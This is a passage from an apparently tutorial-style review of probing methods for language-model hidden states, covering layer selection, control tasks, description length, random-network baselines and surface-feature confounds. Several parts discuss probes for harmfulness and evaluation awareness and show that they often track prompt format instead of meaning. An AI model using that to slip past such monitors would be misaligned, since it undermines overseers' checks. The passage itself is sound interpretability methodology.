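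*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. Its probes handled simple tasks well in shallow layers, while harder tasks typically needed deeper ones. This explanation is plausible, since each layer can build on the results of the ones below, but the same pattern could appear if all concepts developed at the same relative rate. For example, the separation between two classes might grow steadily with depth, reaching four standard deviations at the top layer for an easy concept and two for a hard one. By the formula given earlier, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.92 when the separation is two standard deviations, which happens halfway up the network for the easy concept and only at the top for the hard one. The hard concept would seem to develop later, even though both concepts had reached the same fraction of their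 final separation at every depth.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared 58 properties of words, including how common a word is, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it, across ten models. They read the hidden states at the word itself in three settings: the word alone, the word at the end of the question "What is the meaning of the word…", and the word in 50 natural sentences, averaged. The order in which the properties were most accessible across layers was fairly stable, with frequency in early layers and concreteness and pleasantness in later ones.

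The layer curves peaked later and more clearly for words alone than for words in context. With context, the curves stayed at 80% to 90% of their maximum through much of the network.

Tikhomirova and Wulff also report that the last layer was never the best for any property in any model. However, which layer comes out best depends on the measure. They score each layer by selectivity, which is R² on the real ratings minus R² on shuffled ones. R² is the share of variance that a probe explains, and it goes below zero when the probe predicts worse than a constant would. On shuffled ratings it was as low as −0.58. If two layers both reach an R² of 0.5 on the real ratings but score −0.05 and −0.30 on shuffled ones, their selectivities are 0.55 and 0.80, so the layer where the probe overfits more looks better. In encoder models, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity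 and 30% by plain R², compared with about 20% if the best layers were spread evenly.

In the word-association study described earlier, Schiekiera and colleagues found that the best layer depended heavily on the prompt. They compared the similarities between words' hidden states with the model's own choices of related words. When a fixed prompt focused on the word, for instance by asking what it means, the match was best about 30% of the way through the layers. When they averaged each word's hidden states over 50 natural sentences, it was best at about 72%. The models, words and choices were the same in both cases.

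They suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes different senses and topics, which dilutes the word's own signal. Across the early and middle layers, the match was 0.31 with averaging and 0.47 with the focused prompts. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiments, though, averaging over sentences gave the best results of the three settings. The readout may explain part of this difference, because their probes could pick out whichever directions predicted a rating, whereas a cosine uses every coordinate. The two studies also compare the hidden states with different things, which may also contribute.

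The best layers are higher still at the end of a prompt that asks for one word. Lin and colleagues tested two such prompts on three models and found that the second-to-last layer was the best or very close to it. This makes sense if the prompt turns the meaning of the text into a prediction of the next word, because the layers that prepare the prediction then also help summarise the text.

| What the researchers tested | Hidden states they read | Best depth |
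|---|---|---|
| Word senses in Llama 2 | At the word | 19% to 25% |
| Related words (Schiekiera and colleagues) | At the word, in a prompt that focuses on it | About 30% |
| Related words (Schiekiera and colleagues) | At the word, averaged over 50 sentences | About 72% |
| Text classification (Odonnat and colleagues) | Average over the text | 50% to 70% |
| Sentence similarity (Lin and colleagues) | Last token of a prompt asking for one word | Second-to-last layer (best or nearly so) |

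Probing for a review's verdict at "was" in "Overall, the meal was" is probably most similar to the case in the last row, because this prompt also leads the model to predict a word that summarises the review. But that row is based on cosine similarity, and a trained probe may find the verdict in much earlier layers than those where it affects the next word.

### Following a fact through the prompt

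All of these results concern where information is readable. Causal tracing instead looks for the hidden states that make a difference to the model's answer. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2022, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". The procedure takes three runs:

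1. Run the model on the prompt and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but patch in a single hidden state h(l, t) from the first run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Repeating the third step for every layer and token produces a map of effects across the prompt. Over about 1,000 facts, the effects were large in two regions. One was at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle", in the early to middle layers, peaking around layer 15 of 48. The other was at the last prompt token, in the late layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward steps at the subject's last token retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

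Some of this pattern would appear in any model. Patching the last prompt token after the final layer must restore the answer completely, since the model predicts from that vector alone. Patching the same token at layer 0 has no effect, because the noise never touched its embedding. At the subject's last token, the effect must vanish by the final layer, because no later attention step can read the patched vector. The effect therefore had to move from the subject to the end of the prompt. The experiment shows at what depth it moves and that a single subject token carries much of it.

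The best layer for probing a fact can therefore differ between token positions. A probe for the city might succeed at "Needle" a third of the way through the layers, but at "downtown" only in much later layers.

Information about a subject can also be spread over several tokens. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) found that early feed-forward layers strongly influence answers about drug groups. Probes on the sum of the hidden states across a drug group's tokens separated the classes almost perfectly, but probes on single tokens did much worse, so the paper concludes that the information is distributed over the tokens. Causal masking probably contributes to the gap, because the first token of a long name cannot attend to the rest of it.

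### What "best layer" can mean

The layer with the highest score on test data is usually considered the best, but this ranking means little when the scores are nearly equal. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested document search that combines one vector for the whole document with vectors for its individual tokens. The document vector always came from the last layer, while the token vectors came from different layers. In a model with 28 layers, the scores varied by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28. Layer 20 scored highest, at 80.16, and the last layer scored 80.10. Always taking the document vector from the last layer probably reduced the differences. In another model, the last layer scored over 2.5 points higher than every intermediate layer.

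The peak can easily move from one test sample to another. For example, a researcher might test probes on 200 held-out restaurant reviews and find that the probes for layers 14 and 20 are both right or both wrong on 190 of them. If layer 14 is right on six of the other ten and layer 20 on four, layer 14 leads by one percentage point. If the two were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so another sample could easily put layer 20 ahead. Resampling the test reviews many times and recording the best layer each time shows how uncertain the peak is. A later section covers a reanalysis in which peaks proved unstable.

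Tikhomirova and Wulff summarise each curve by its centre of mass, which uses all the layers:

centre of mass = Σ (l / L) · s(l) / Σ s(l)

L is the number of layers, and s(l) is the amount by which layer l's score exceeds that of the worst layer. Suppose probes at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of depth have accuracies of 70%, 88%, 90%, 89% and 80%. The peak is at 60% of depth, and the centre of mass is at 66%. If the accuracies at 40% and 60% of depth were instead 90% and 89%, the peak would move to 40%, while the centre of mass would stay at 66%. The centre of mass is more stable, but the layer it falls on need not be special. If the curve is flat, for example, the centre of mass falls near the middle of the network.

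The first layer that comes close to the maximum is more useful than either of these for finding when the model computes something, since a plateau can continue for many layers afterward. For steering, the best layer is the one where an intervention has the desired effect, and probes may not identify it. In the emotion study described earlier, readings predicted preferences about equally well at every depth, but steering worked mainly in the middle layers.

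Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of layer. Suppose one model scores 70% in its last layer and 80% in its best, while another scores 75% and 76%. The second looks better if the researcher reads only the last layer. As *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* points out, last-layer comparisons partly rank models by how close the last layer is to the best one.

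### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Even if the hidden states contained no information about a label, the best of many layers would look better than chance. Suppose the test set has 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews, and that none of the probes has learned anything. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of:

√((100 + 100 + 1) / (12 · 100 · 100)) ≈ 0.041

On average, the largest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 32 independent layers would therefore have an average AUROC of about 0.585 (0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041). The best layer's AUROC would exceed 0.62 in one study out of twenty. Trying five token positions as well would raise the average to about 0.61.

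Real layers are not independent, because each one starts from the hidden state of the layer below. If the errors of every pair of layers had correlation ρ, the best layer's average excess over 0.5 would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the best layer would average about 0.54. More test data also reduces the inflation. With 1,000 reviews in each class, the best layer would average only about 0.53 even if the layers were independent.

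The usual remedy is to choose the layer using data that are not used for the final score. With 1,000 reviews, a researcher could train a probe for each layer on 600, choose the layer whose probe scores best on another 200, and report only that layer's score on the last 200. Reviews of the same restaurant should all go into the same group, because otherwise a probe that has learned to recognise the restaurant could score well on all three groups.

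If there are too few reviews for this, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts and holds out each in turn, choosing a layer using only the other four parts and scoring it on the held-out part. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The spread of the chosen layers gives a rough idea of how well the data determine the peak.

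Researchers can also fix the depth in advance. Odonnat and colleagues recommend 60%, which is the nineteenth layer of a 32-layer model under their numbering. They chose this figure using the same tasks on which they report its gains, so those gains may be slightly overstated, but using it on new data avoids this problem. A depth chosen for averages over tokens may be too shallow for the last prompt token, so it is safer to take one from earlier experiments with the same kind of prompt.

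When a study has searched all the layers, a permutation test can show how much of the best score could be due to the search. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probes for every layer and records the highest AUROC, then repeats this several hundred times. The highest AUROC with the real labels should exceed nearly all of these. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between layers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate them.

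## Telling the model's representation from the probe's own learning

Suppose a researcher chooses a layer on separate data, and the probe for that layer then classifies 95% of new restaurant reviews correctly. The language model stayed fixed throughout, but the probe learned from hundreds of labelled reviews. Its score may therefore show what the probe learned about reviews instead of what the model represents. Step by step, the objection runs:

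1. The probe gets its weights from labelled examples.
2. With thousands of weights, it can learn a great variety of tasks, including arbitrary ones.
3. The hidden states carry enough detail about the text for the probe to work out the label itself, for instance from single words.
4. A high score is therefore compatible with a model that never formed a verdict on the meal.

The first premise is true of every trained probe. The second and third are matters of degree.

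### What a linear probe can fit

To fit 1,000 training labels exactly, a linear probe has to solve 1,000 equations:

w · h(i) + b = y(i), for i = 1, …, 1,000

Here h(i) is the hidden state for review i, and y(i) is +1 or −1. With 4,096 dimensions there are 4,097 unknowns, the weights and the constant b. A solution exists for any choice of labels if the hidden states are in general position, meaning here that none is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. There are 2^1000 ways to label the reviews, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and some linear probe fits each one. Even with 8,194 examples, linear probes could fit half of the possible labellings.

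Researchers test probes on new reviews because a probe that has only fitted arbitrary labels will do no better than chance on them. But a probe can pass this test by learning which words tend to go with which label. If "cold" occurs mostly in unfavourable reviews, a probe that detects this word will do well on new reviews too, whether or not the model has combined the words into an overall judgement of the review.

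The third premise has surprisingly strong support. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same hidden state at the last token, before or after training. The exceptions require parameter values that random initialisation has zero probability of producing. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

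In principle, the hidden state at "was" identifies the entire review. But the proof treats hidden states as exact real numbers, so two states that differ only in the tenth decimal place count as different. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues use to reconstruct prompts also needs the hidden states at every position of a layer. The theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe could recover the review from one vector, so researchers have to measure how much a particular probe can do by itself.

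### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns on its own. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word in both the training and test data. "Soup", for example, might be labelled a past-tense verb everywhere. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

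Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Even the linear probe memorised a lot. The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity was of little use for grammar. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably make the networks more selective.

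Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer and that the probe relies on this when it predicts the real tags.

That is plausible, but selectivity measures what a probe could memorise and doesn't show what it did memorise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best solution to the control task is a look-up table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorisation.

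The control score also depends on the hidden states, since they have to supply the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for the score, after a method that had looked highly selective by another test reached 74% on random tags. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows Pythia models through training. Selectivity for two measures of sentence structure was negative at every checkpoint, because word identity was easier to read from the hidden states than either measure, but it rose steadily during training. So negative selectivity is weak evidence that a property is absent, and a change in selectivity can be more informative than its level.

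### Random labels for whole prompts

The method needs changing when each text has only one hidden state. The word "soup" occurs in many sentences, so a random label for it can carry over from the training data to the test data. A complete review normally occurs only once, so if a researcher labels each review by flipping a coin, the test labels are unrelated to the training data and every probe will score at chance, however flexible it is.

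Researchers often report this kind of control anyway. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes to sort prompts into three classes by the state of the evidence in them. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 33.2% over 13 models, and the paper concludes that the probes don't simply separate arbitrary classes. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that attends to many tokens predicted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, against 28% with random labels. These controls can expose a bug or a leak between training and test data. They provide very little evidence about a probe's capacity, because a probe that had memorised every training label would also score at chance.

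Random labels test a probe's capacity only if they attach to something that repeats, such as a topic, a template or a position. Suppose the 1,000 reviews cover 40 dishes. A researcher could flip a coin for each dish and use the result to label all of its reviews. Accuracy on new reviews would then measure how well the probe can recognise dishes and memorise a label for each.

Another control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among reviews of the same dish. Say that half the dishes get 80% favourable reviews and the other half 20%. After shuffling, the verdict on an individual review is random, but a probe that recognises the dish can still reach an AUROC of 0.80:

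0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

The first term covers pairs with a favourable review of a popular dish and an unfavourable review of an unpopular one. The second covers pairs in which the dishes are equally popular, where the probe performs at chance. An AUROC of 0.85 on the real labels would be much less impressive compared with this figure. Alternatively, the researcher can split the data by dish, as with restaurants earlier, which removes the shortcut instead of measuring it.

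### Position in a chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) based both controls on position. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 reasoning tasks, using one prompt to request step-by-step reasoning and another to request only the answer. They then took the hidden state at each token of the written reasoning and patched it into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the state "recovering"; otherwise, they labelled it "failed".

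A linear probe predicted this label from the state. At each model's main layer, it reached an average AUROC of 0.836 on LLaMA and 0.796 on Qwen. All states from one question stayed on the same side of the split, so the probe could not benefit from having seen other parts of the same reasoning.

States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The "origin" control gives all states at the same position, such as the 50th token, the same random label. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

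| Average AUROC | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The middle row shows that the probes could decode position to some extent. The last row is more relevant to the objection because it shows how little a probe gained from the positions' success rates. The real probe beat this control on every task in both models, though on Causal Judgement with Qwen its AUROC was only 0.524 and the margin only 0.042.

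A probe might recover the answer from the state just before it is written simply because the model is about to produce it. Phrases that introduce answers also repeat, as positions do, and a probe could learn to recognise them. Shuffling the labels among states at the same token, such as "is" or an equals sign, would test for this.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a similar idea to small models trained on artificial sequence tasks. It swaps labels between whole sequences, so a control probe can learn only how common each label is at each position. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes stayed at 24% accuracy, exactly what position alone allows, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

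### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between what the probe learned and what the hidden states encode. They define probing as estimating mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the property, such as the verdict, and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new data is at least H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information R carries about T. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and there is no point in asking whether it "just learned the task".

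Under this definition, a layer curve from perfect probes would reveal nothing about the model. By the data processing inequality from earlier, the hidden state cannot contain more information about the verdict than the text does, and it contains exactly as much if no two texts share a hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues considered that condition a mild assumption about BERT, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved it for the last token of decoder-only models. The curve at "was" would therefore jump from zero at the embedding to its maximum after layer 1 and stay flat. It would measure only how predictable verdicts are from reviews.

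The usual reply is that the information has to be easy to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues largely accept it. Their experiments illustrate why by comparing how much information BERT's hidden states and fastText's static word vectors contain about parts of speech. In theory BERT's hidden states contain at least as much, because each one determines the word. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque it was 0.06 bits lower. The probes had limited training data, and some learned more easily from the fastText vectors.

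For a language model, ease of extraction matters for the same reason. Its later layers also have limited capacity, and a difference in the tenth decimal place is unlikely to affect the model's output. Accepting this argument means giving up the idea that a probe simply detects whether information is present. The result is then about both a hidden state and a particular kind of probe, trained on a particular amount of data.

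### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that takes this effort into account. It treats the labels as a message between two people who both have the hidden states of the 1,000 reviews. Only one of them has the labels, and that person wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that their shared probe assigns to the correct label. This is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9, and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

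At first they have no probe, so each label costs 1 bit. After the first block they both train a probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and train again. The total is the online code length:

L = t(1) · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(i)(labels in block i + 1)

Here t(1) is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and p(i) is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose that probes on layers 14 and 28 end up equally accurate when trained on all the reviews, but learn at different speeds:

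| Reviews | Probe trained on | Layer 14, bits per label | Layer 28, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 101 to 200 | First 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201 to 400 | First 200 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 401 to 1,000 | First 400 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 260 bits | 510 bits |

For layer 14, the sum is 100 + 30 + 40 + 90 = 260 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the labels without a probe. Probes on both layers reach the same final accuracy, but the verdict is easier to learn from layer 14.

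Voita and Titov applied this method to the tagging tasks of Hewitt and Liang, using a large neural probe. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the code for the random tags was about 1.7 times as long, at 302 kilobits against 173. In the first layer above the embeddings, the code was 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Another version of the method, which explicitly includes the description of the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results.

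Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second layers changed with the random seed, while their code lengths stayed well apart. Code length is therefore a good alternative when many layers have nearly the same accuracy. However, it does not show which regularity the probe found. If every favourable review contained the word "delicious", the code would be very short, but that would not be evidence that the model represents sentiment.

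### Untrained models

Researchers can find out more directly what the model's training contributed by training the same probe on the hidden states of a network with the same architecture but random weights. In Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, described earlier, layers with random weights already made the digits much easier to classify.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found a similar effect with text. They tagged words using LSTMs, a kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. When they trained the probe on all the data, an untrained LSTM came within 3 points of the best trained one at tagging parts of speech and within 8 points on a more detailed grammatical task.

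Zhang and Bowman found that the gap between trained and untrained networks widened greatly when they trained the probe on only 1% of the sentences. In the first layer, accuracy on parts of speech fell from about 94% to 74.5% for the untrained network, below the 81.8% from always choosing a word's most common tag. For a trained language model, it fell only from 96.7% to 94.8%. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough data, the probe on the untrained network memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and the probes on untrained networks did better than those on any trained one.

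A random network mixes the words of the text arbitrarily but keeps much of the information about which words they were, so comparing it with a trained model shows how much training made a property easier to read. The result also depends on which weights are random. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above, whereas *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) randomises entire models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Its search for readable features scored 0.60 to 0.68 on the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained ones. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

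When the label depends on several steps of computation, a probe's baseline accuracy on an untrained model can be close to chance. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probes small transformers that follow a chain of links from one item to the next. On an untrained model, accuracy stayed within 0.008 of chance.

One random network is a small sample, since another draw of the weights would give a different score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends treating random networks as a null hypothesis. Under this test, a researcher can claim that training produced a representation only if the trained model's score exceeds nearly all the scores from many random networks. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance.

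### Harmfulness before training

An experiment from 2026 shows how much this baseline can reveal about a test set. The researchers probed for harmfulness at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence or financial crime, they compared 1,000 harmful requests from one data set with ordinary requests from another. Their probe used the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 15, and they tested it on new requests from the same two data sets.

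The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 from near initialisation and stayed close to the maximum throughout training. A model that has barely begun training cannot have learned what harm is, so the two sets of requests must differ in ways that random layers preserve, most obviously in their words.

The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the test requests. At early checkpoints, the AUROC for some kinds of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum. On other test sets, which paired harmful requests with harmless versions of the same structure, the AUROC started near chance and mostly rose with training. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions so that their structure differed again, the AUROC at early checkpoints was high again. So a probe could separate the classes by sentence structure and format as well as by vocabulary.

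The rise on the matched test sets suggests that the finished model does acquire something like a representation of harmfulness. The original test set could not detect this because the untrained model's score left almost no room for improvement.

A less flexible probe would not have solved the problem. The probe was already a mean difference, which is about as simple as a trained readout can be, and it was tested on new requests. Control tasks and code length probably would not have revealed the problem, since the difference between the two sets was real and easy to learn. For the restaurant reviews, running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights takes little extra work. If the AUROC on that copy is already 0.9, the researcher needs better-matched reviews before comparing probes or layers.

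## Surface features and the wording of the prompt

Suppose the 500 favourable restaurant reviews come from a food magazine and the 500 unfavourable ones from a delivery app. The magazine's reviews are long and mostly about dinners, while the app's are short and mostly about pizza. A probe at "was" could reach an AUROC near 1.0 by detecting any of these differences. Control tasks might not reveal this. A comparison with an untrained model might not either, because training may well make the genre of a text easier for a probe to detect.

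For a given probe, the content of a hidden state is the property the researcher wants to measure, which here is the reviewer's verdict. A probe's score is an artefact if it comes from something else. The score counts as evidence of content if it stays high when the researcher removes or reverses the features that merely accompany the property.

The researcher could remove the difference in source by collecting equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews from each source, the magazine and the app. The researcher could reverse it by keeping the original training data and testing the probe on unfavourable magazine reviews and favourable app reviews. A probe that had learned only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.5 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

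A test that changes the prompt must leave the probed property intact. The forum post *Probing is not enough* describes a probe for whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author removed a single tag from the prompt, while removing a random span of the same length made little difference. The author concludes that the probe tracked the text of the prompt and not the model's thinking. But the tag was also how the model could tell that it was being monitored. Without it, even a model that represents monitoring perfectly would have no monitoring to represent. A better test would convey the same fact in different words.

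### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a classifier that uses the words, length or format of a text but no hidden states. Many researchers use TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives rare words more weight. The baseline should use the same training labels and test set as the probe.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that detect harmful requests with a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from single words and short phrases. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same data sets. Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%.

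With a tie like this, this test set can't show whether the probes rely on words or on a representation of harm in the hidden states. Some labels make a tie almost inevitable. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), text features alone identified questions about events after the model's training cutoff with 94% to 95% accuracy, because the questions mention the year. The probe reached 98.2%. But in predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, the probe beat TF-IDF by 7.4 percentage points. That label depends on what the model does, so the words of the question can't fully determine it.

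Several other probes have beaten their surface baselines. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adapted the word-based comparison to probes that look for a safety classifier's mistakes. The probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while text features caught 7% to 56%. The probes led by at least 21.6 points in every comparison. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified steps in a model's written reasoning, and its probes outperformed word-based classifiers overall in all three models. The exception was breaking a problem into parts, a step that models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

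Beating a word-count baseline by a large margin is weak evidence for a probe if the baseline itself is weak. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model will fall for misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat TF-IDF, a baseline built on weighted word counts, by 0.11 in AUROC. It beat a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty, by only 0.033 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.141).

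### Crossing format with meaning

Researchers can also build a data set with every combination of the property and the feature that usually accompanies it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for an ordinary purpose. Researchers usually build probes for this ability by contrasting benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice, with messages from real users.

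Devbunova added conversational texts from a benchmark and had a language model rewrite user messages as benchmark questions. The user messages were shorter than the benchmark questions (a median of 113 characters against 248), so she sampled them to match the distribution of lengths. The probes used the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of texts that they classified as tests:

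| Texts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational texts from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe clearly followed the format. Giving the user messages an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

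Devbunova takes the right-hand column as evidence that a probe can learn the concept itself once format no longer predicts the label. But each row has its own source, and texts from all four sources were in both the training and the test data, so the probe may only have learned which sources go with which label. The second row makes this likely, because its texts are the opening turns of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, without the questions about them, and contain little to suggest a test. Testing on benchmarks left entirely out of training would be a stricter check.

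Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of format from a model's hidden states in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (finding the best explanation). A probe on the last input token of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. They then used each question's source, number of answer options and reply length to predict its hidden state, subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

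They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format, but the calculation can't show this. All the deductive questions came from one benchmark, so the source and the type of reasoning were the same variable. Subtracting what the source predicts removes the average difference between benchmarks, which is also the average difference between types of reasoning. A linear probe's accuracy would have dropped to roughly chance even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. So neither the original 100% nor the drop is evidence about whether the model represents the type of reasoning. The method would work for the restaurant reviews if the magazine and the app each supplied both verdicts, because subtracting each source's average would then leave the difference between verdicts.

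### Keeping templates and topics out of training

Splitting the reviews by restaurant or dish keeps a probe from scoring well just by recognising the restaurant or dish. For the same reason, researchers can keep whole templates or topics out of training, for example if a language model wrote the reviews from 20 templates. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in a prompt, keeps some base problems out of training and, in a separate test, one of five types of error.

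The results of such tests vary widely. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language lost 37.9% of their performance on texts from other collections, apparently because they had learned to recognise languages and topics. By contrast, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others. For probes applied at the end of the sentence, excluding tests on their own phenomenon lowered the share that succeeded by only 2.2% on average. Accuracy was still 6.6% higher on a probe's own phenomenon than on others, so the probes had also learned some features specific to the phenomenon they were trained on.

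Wang and colleagues report a much larger failure. One of their probes, trained to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions in Gemma-3-27B, was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples but 0.0% accurate on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. HarmBench's requests are mostly phrased as instructions, which was the format of the harmless examples in the probe's training data.

However, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy here is the share that the probe flagged at a fixed threshold. A shift in the scores can greatly lower this share even if harmful requests still tend to score above harmless ones, as with Tsatsos's threshold, described earlier. Wang and colleagues also tried three layers. Even in the first, where the model has done very little processing, accuracy on the original data sets was between 94% and 98%. Success on those data sets therefore required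 almost no understanding of the requests.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs computation and whether it changes something, such as by making a booking. For half of the training data, they had a language model write eight requests for each of many scenarios, one for each combination of the three properties, so that the scenario alone could not predict the label. They kept some scenarios and five subject areas entirely out of training. Probes on the last prompt token got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests, depending on the model.

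They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes were 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. The baselines went beyond word counts and included a classifier on sentence embeddings from another neural network.

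The result is weaker for one of the three properties, whether a request changes something. Choo and colleagues labelled this property according to the request's verbs, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user means to book one. The probe could therefore have reached its 99.24% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B by detecting verbs.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in the property and in as little else as possible. The Tylenol prompts described earlier, which varied only the dose, were of this kind. "The soup arrived cold" and "The soup arrived hot" are a minimal pair for the verdict on a meal, but a probe could separate many such pairs just by detecting the word "cold". Adding a second item prevents this:

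| | … arrived cold | … arrived hot |
|---|---|---|
| The soup … | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| The beer … | Favourable | Unfavourable |

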